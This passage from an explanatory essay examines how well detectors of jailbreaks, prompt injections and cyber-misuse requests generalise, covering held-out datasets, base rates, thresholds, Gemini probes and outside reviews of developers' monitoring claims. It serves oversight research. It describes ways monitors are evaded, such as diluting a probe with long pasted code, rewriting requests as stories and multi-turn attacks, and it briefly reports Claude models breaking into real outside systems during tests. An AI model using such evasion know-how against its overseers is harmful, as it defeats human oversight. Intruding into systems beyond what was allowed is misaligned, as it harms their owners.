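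Training on another dataset of the same kind clearly helped with harmful requests but made almost no difference on average for jailbreaks and injections. The effect varied among injection datasets, and accuracy on one set of email injections rose by 10 points when the other injection datasets were removed from training. Still, these results suggest that a new source can be harder for a classifier to handle than a new type of attack.

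### Later tests

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) ran LODO tests on newer models with 13 datasets, nine of which contain attacks. They tried adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and read the activations at that instruction. The table gives averages over the nine datasets, without and with the instruction.

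| Language model | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.7% → 93.6% | 31% → 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 91.7% → 94.9% | 18% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.2% → 94.7% | 30% → 35% |

The instruction helped, but even the best of these probes missed about half of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. AUROC was also an unreliable guide to the share of attacks caught at that false alarm rate. When David and Fomin replaced the words "malicious" and "benign" with the meaningless labels A and B, Llama's AUROC stayed almost as high, but that share fell to 22%, lower than with no instruction.

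Both authors work at Zenity, so this is not an independent replication. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides independent evidence from 15 released prompt-injection detectors. Liu tested them on BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, tables and code, and on AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate AI agents at work.

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of injections at a 1% false alarm rate, but it caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so about half of all pairs of detectors changed order. Between the two agent simulations, τ was 0.28, so a little over a third of the pairs changed order, about the same share as for image detectors between ImageNet-1K's near and far outliers.

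PIGuard's training data explains its results. The data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but not the attacks used in the test. It also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks, so training on an attack's text evidently didn't help when the surrounding document looked different. The best detector on both agent simulations was trained on injections in documents and tool responses, and Liu found none of the test attacks in the five relevant training datasets.

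False alarms were more predictable. The detectors ranked similarly by false alarm rate on the two agent simulations (τ = 0.67), so testing on one kind of agent data may help predict false alarms on another.

Some vendors now run leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) tests on their own detectors. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) include one in every evaluation of their company's detector, using 16 public benchmarks. The detector scored well below its average on one benchmark, which they attribute to that benchmark's role-playing prompts.

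### Is LODO too harsh?

A company can retrain its classifier on a new dataset when one appears, and cross-validation might then estimate the classifier's performance better than LODO does. LODO can also remove a lot of useful training data. BIPIA alone supplies 29% of Fomin's malicious prompts, and few operators would discard that much data before facing a new source.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) offers the best support for this objection. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. This drop in detection is much smaller than in most LODO tests.

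At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while one retrained every week missed 0.3%. The retraining needed no new human labels because each round used the detector's earlier decisions as labels.

This success depended on attacks changing slowly and on the first detector being well trained. When the first detector had only a week of labelled data, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate after retraining on its own labels, compared with 98.0% without retraining. Piet and colleagues also expect self-training to fail on a completely new kind of attack, since a detector that misses the attack will label it benign and then train on that wrong label. They propose a separate monitor for such cases, which checks whether a suspicious prompt can make a model answer other harmful questions.

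Their test also uses prompts from later dates than the training data, but not from new sources. Nearly all the jailbreaks come from two collections and all the benign prompts from a third, so a detector could again improve its score by recognising the source. The results are therefore good evidence that retraining can keep up with gradual change in known sources, but they provide little evidence about a sudden change of source.

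Adding data for a new attack can also weaken detection of others. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed the example prompts that some detectors use for comparison, the detectors sometimes caught more of one family of attacks but fewer of another. An operator who retrains a detector would need to test it on the old attacks again.

Retraining also has to wait until someone notices the failure. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial classifier that went through six rounds of updates, each begun only after the system had confirmed a new kind of jailbreak or harmful content in live traffic. LODO is a reasonable test of how a classifier performs before such an update, when it first receives prompts from a new source. The test may even be too lenient, because the held-out attacks are fixed, while real attackers can keep changing a prompt until it gets through.

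## How much can a benchmark score tell us about a monitor on a frontier system?

Leave-one-dataset-out tests are closer to real use than cross-validation, but they don't measure everything that the operator of a monitor on a frontier system (one of the most capable AI models) needs to know. The operator has to set the threshold before harmful inputs arrive, keep false alarms tolerable as normal traffic changes, and catch kinds of harm that nobody collected for a test. An average AUROC is calculated without a fixed threshold, using a single set of normal inputs and only anomalies that somebody has already found.

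### One true alarm in a thousand

Suppose one input in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful inputs and falsely flags 1% of the normal ones. Its AUROC must be at least 0.94, however it performs at other thresholds.

Out of 10 million inputs, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 normal inputs. The share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 99{,}999} \approx 0.00095$$

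or about one in 1,050. Catching all 100 harmful inputs would barely help, since one alarm in 1,000 would then be true. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more and make it one in 106. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could falsely flag only about one normal input in 105,000.

A false alarm rate that low is hard even to measure. If a monitor flags none of $n$ normal inputs, we can be 95% confident only that its false alarm rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 normal inputs with no false alarms. If the monitor flagged none of the 45,000 ordinary photographs in OpenOOD's full-spectrum ImageNet test, we could conclude only that the rate is below about one in 15,000.

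The monitor in the example can still be useful. It cuts the number of inputs that need a closer look by a factor of 100, which helps if the closer look takes few resources. But a single alarm isn't enough to justify blocking a user or shutting down a system.

### Five datasets and the next one

Suppose a monitor has done well on $K$ outlier datasets, with error rates $e_1, \dots, e_K$. What does this imply about its error $e_{K+1}$ on the next kind of outlier?

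We need some assumption that connects the next dataset to the tested ones. The usual one is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the $K+1$ error rates is equally likely. Each dataset then has the same chance of being the worst, so, ignoring ties,

$$P\left(e_{K+1} > \max(e_1, \dots, e_K)\right) = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

OpenOOD's ImageNet suite has five outlier datasets, so the chance that a detector does worse on the next one than on any of those five is one in six. Reducing that chance to one in 20 takes 19 datasets, and one in 100 takes 99. Adding images to the existing datasets doesn't reduce it, because even a dataset as large as SSB-hard counts as only one.

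An operator will usually meet more than one new kind of outlier. With $m$ new kinds, the chance that at least one is worse than everything tested is

$$\frac{m}{K+m}$$

With five tested datasets and five new ones, that probability is one half. These probabilities apply before anyone has seen the scores, and they don't measure how much worse the new result would be.

Assuming exchangeability makes a monitor look more reliable than it is likely to be on an unforeseen failure. Benchmark makers use existing datasets with labels and plenty of examples, and an unforeseen failure has none of these. Developers also revise a monitor after seeing its scores, which tends to improve its results on the tested datasets more than on the next one. Fi-ImageNet-1K shows how a deliberate search for hard cases breaks exchangeability. If it had been exchangeable with the 14 datasets that Rozumnyi and colleagues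 compared it with, it would have had only a one-in-15 chance of being the hardest. It was the hardest by FPR@95, but they had searched for images that people had already confused with ImageNet classes.

Attackers search for hard cases too. Suppose an attacker has 20 methods, all exchangeable with the five kinds of attack that a developer tested. The chance that at least one of them works better than all five is 20/25, or 80%. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt would do even better.

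The same problem arises when developers write the attacks themselves. Before deployment there are no real examples of an AI agent doing serious harm, so developers test their monitors on invented ones. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested a language model that reviews an agent's actions. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending only on the method used to generate them. A developer's choice of method could therefore change the reported miss rate by a factor of about a hundred. According to AISI, showing that invented attacks are representative of real ones is an unsolved problem.

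### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed public account of building such a monitor. It describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash computes anyway, so running them costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as querying a second language model. The task is difficult because attackers, defenders and security students ask similar questions.

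The test data differed from the training data in several ways:

- **Length.** The short attacks in the training data have fewer than 10,000 tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that a model reads. The long test prompts surround a request with whole code repositories, and the normal ones average over 900,000 tokens.
- **Disguise.** Some test attacks use published jailbreaks. In others, Gemini 2.5 Pro has rewritten the request as part of a story. Neither kind appears in training.
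- **Normal traffic.** The training prompts include traffic from one Google product, while the validation and test prompts come from another. The validation set has no coding prompts and the corresponding test set has only coding prompts.

The tests also include conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The training data has different conversations of this kind.

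Kramár and colleagues fixed each probe's threshold $\tau$ on the validation data by minimising a weighted average of its error rates $e_i$:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. The first weight is large because attacks are rare. The last column of the table gives the weighted error on the test data.

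| Classifier | Long normal prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
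| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 38.1% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

Linear probes and attention probes can both miss attacks in long inputs. A linear probe scores each token and takes the mean. If a 1,000-token attack scores 10 per token, its mean is 10. If the same attack appears among 899,000 ordinary tokens that score −1 each, the mean falls to −0.99, almost the same as for harmless text. An attention probe takes a weighted mean, with weights that depend on the activations, but it also missed most of the attacks in long inputs.

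Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. Suppose an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59%. The 20-head version, which sums 20 such maxima, flagged 82% of the long normal prompts.

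The rolling-window probe combines the two ideas by taking a weighted mean within each window of ten tokens and then using the highest of these means. One odd token therefore matters less, and the rest of the prompt can't dilute the attack. The probe did almost as well on long inputs as the attention probe trained on them, which took 22 times the resources to train. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for their further experiments after seeing its test results, so its figures may slightly overstate its performance.

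Choosing a monitor by weighted error could have been a bad mistake. The ordinary attention probe had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller language model (3.5% against 3.7%), but it missed 88% of the long attacks. An attacker who knew this could evade the probe just by pasting in a lot of code.

The new design solved the length problem but still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and two fifths of the rewritten ones. No classifier was best on every test set. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

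Google has since deployed probes for cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that deployment. The error rates in the table come from test sets, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes raise false alarms. The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and caught 91% of short attacks. At those rates, if one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 770 would be correct.

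### A threshold that moves with the traffic

The Gemini team set its thresholds on one kind of normal traffic and tested them on another. This mismatch did little harm on the short coding prompts, but it can do much more, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with jailbreak detectors on four older open models.

They set each threshold to flag 5% of Dolly's instructions, then applied it to ToxicChat, a set of prompts that real people typed into a chatbot. The table shows the results for a linear probe trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. The attacks belong to 12 jailbreak families that were not in the probe's training data.

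| Language model | ToxicChat prompts flagged, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from real users, 5% target | Attacks caught, threshold from real users, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

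The probe on Llama-2 seemed to catch 95% of attacks with 5% false alarms. On real users' prompts, it produced four times as many false alarms as intended, and after a correction for this, it caught 71% of attacks. At a target of 1% false alarms, it caught 36%, although its AUROC was 0.95.

Chance doesn't explain the extra false alarms. With only 200 Dolly prompts to set the threshold, chance could plausibly produce a false alarm rate of up to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of 20 combinations had false alarm rates above 5%. Thresholds set on either collection of real prompts worked better on the other collection than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not perfectly.

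Part of the cause is a kind of leakage in the normal data, since the probe's benign training examples included other Dolly prompts. The probe therefore gives Dolly's prompts unusually low scores, and a threshold based on those scores is too low for prompts from other sources.

Even the right threshold can miss most of a family of attacks. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt with benign and malicious examples at each layer, had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2 for SAA, a family of attacks that adds a special suffix to the request. It caught 11% of these attacks with a threshold that flagged 5.4% of real users' prompts, and would have caught them all with one that flagged 7.6%.

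A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at its chosen threshold, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. If every attack scored higher than exactly 94% of normal prompts, the AUROC would be 0.94, but a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch none of them. Similar attacks often get similar scores, so a small change in the threshold can take a monitor from catching nearly all of a family of attacks to catching nearly none.

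Replacing a third of MTK's malicious examples from one dataset with prompts shaped like SAA raised its detection of SAA on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%. Average detection of the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73% on Llama-3, and from 47% to 10% on Mistral. Tehabsim and colleagues also reran MTK's released evaluation with about 50 random seeds per model. The seed MTK's makers chose gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't infer why the makers chose as they did, but the results show that a single published run can be unrepresentative.

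The tests used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and published attacks. Frontier monitors may do better, but they face attackers who adapt.

### How much of this carries over from images?

A developer could reasonably object that most of the evidence about outlier datasets comes from small image classifiers. A frontier monitor may be a large language model that reads whole transcripts, or a probe trained on labelled examples of a particular harm, and it doesn't have to recognise everything unusual. A developer choosing a monitor for Gemini would get almost no help from knowing that ASH beats the nearest-neighbour detector on ImageNet-1K but loses to it on CIFAR-10's near outliers.

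The causes of those reversals are more relevant than the rankings, and they also occur in language models. Johnston and colleagues found that detection got worse on many tasks when they varied the names that marked an anomaly, and Fomin's classifiers did worse on datasets they had not trained on. Long prompts exposed failures in the Gemini probes, much as blank images exposed failures in image detectors with good average scores. Narrowing the target doesn't remove the problem, since the Gemini probes had to detect only one kind of harm and some still missed it when the prompt length changed.

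Contaminated test data can make a monitor look worse than it is, as it does with image detectors. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors caused some of their probes' poor results. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that HarmBench's method had classed as harmful and found that only three would be of practical use to someone planning harm. They therefore count the attack prompts a detector catches rather than the harm it prevents. But bad labels can't explain why one probe missed 88% of the long attacks and another missed 3%, because both were tested on the same prompts.

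### What extra layers can do

The strongest reply to the base-rate problem is that alarms can be checked before anyone acts on them. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 95 harmful inputs and about 100,000 normal ones. If a second monitor reviewed those inputs, and it also caught 95% of harmful inputs and falsely flagged 1% of normal ones, about 90 harmful inputs and 1,000 normal ones would remain. About one alarm in 12 would then be true.

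That calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. If the second monitor is often wrong on the same inputs as the first, and so forwards half of the false alarms, only about one in 555 of the alarms it forwards is true. The second monitor also can't catch anything the first one missed, because it reviews only the first one's alarms.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages after its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, or one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts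 that Claude reviewed.

Finding all four is encouraging, but it is a small test on known cases. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, so a better detector would not have caught that case.

Layers can also run side by side, with an alarm from any of them triggering a review. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a simple measure of how improbable a prompt's wording is. At a 1% target, it caught every SAA attack on three of the four models. The linear probe caught none. Over all 12 families, the wording measure caught only 12% to 17% on those three models, so it would be a poor monitor alone but would work well alongside the probe.

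How well layering works against unknown attacks depends on whether the layers miss the same ones. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. A monitor and an agent with similar training might well overlook the same things. If each of two layers misses 20% of attacks, together they miss 4% when their mistakes are independent and 20% when their mistakes are identical. To find out which figure is closer, a developer has to test both layers on the same attacks.

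### How outside evaluators judged one developer's case

Developers usually present monitoring as one part of a larger argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report says safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

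METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

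They also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version had no way to discover this, much like someone who sees a benchmark average without the results for each dataset.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal report, so it assesses the written argument, not the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change before publication.

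METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different claim, that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It accepted the claim based on other evidence but found the argument in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". A monitor may likewise be better than its published evidence can show, but outsiders can't assume that it is.

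### What a developer could publish

Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. As a remedy, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside a company, test its specific safety claims and report the results publicly. monika_j and Hobbhahn list claims about monitoring that a developer should be able to support. The first three are that its monitors cover all internal uses of its models, would detect an AI system running without authorisation, and can themselves be trusted. A benchmark score is mainly relevant to the second claim, about detection.

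To make such a score informative, a developer could publish:

- **Results for each dataset**, at a threshold fixed beforehand, with the number of examples, their source and the method used to generate any invented attacks.
- **The worst result** beside the average, for both missed attacks and false alarms.
- **Results on held-out datasets**, which nobody used to train the monitor, tune it or set its threshold. An outside evaluator could keep some of them secret, since a dataset stops being held out once developers start improving their scores on it.
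- **False alarms on shifted normal traffic**, such as longer prompts, new products and other languages, like the Swahili conversations in MOOD.
- **The number of real alarms** over a stated period, how many of them reviewers confirmed, and which systems the monitor did not cover.

Kramár and colleagues already provide much of this for the Gemini probes. For the rolling-window probe, a short version could look like this:

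| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted average error | 2.6% |
| Worst result on attacks | 42.5% missed (requests rewritten as stories) |
| Worst result on normal inputs | 11.5% flagged (harmless conversations about security) |
| Kinds of attack absent from training | 3.0% of long attacks, 2.4% of published jailbreaks and 42.5% of rewritten requests missed |
| Shifted normal traffic | 0.7% of short coding prompts and 1.2% of long ones flagged |

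The first row alone would give a very different impression of the probe.

Developers have good reason to withhold some of this, because a list of a monitor's weaknesses also helps attackers. They could publish miss rates for broad categories of attack and show the specific attacks only to outside evaluators. The evaluators could say publicly whether the categories obscure anything important, as METR did about the examples it saw.

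The results would also need regular updates. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. A probe depends on one model's activations, so a developer who replaces the model has to retrain the probe and repeat the tests.
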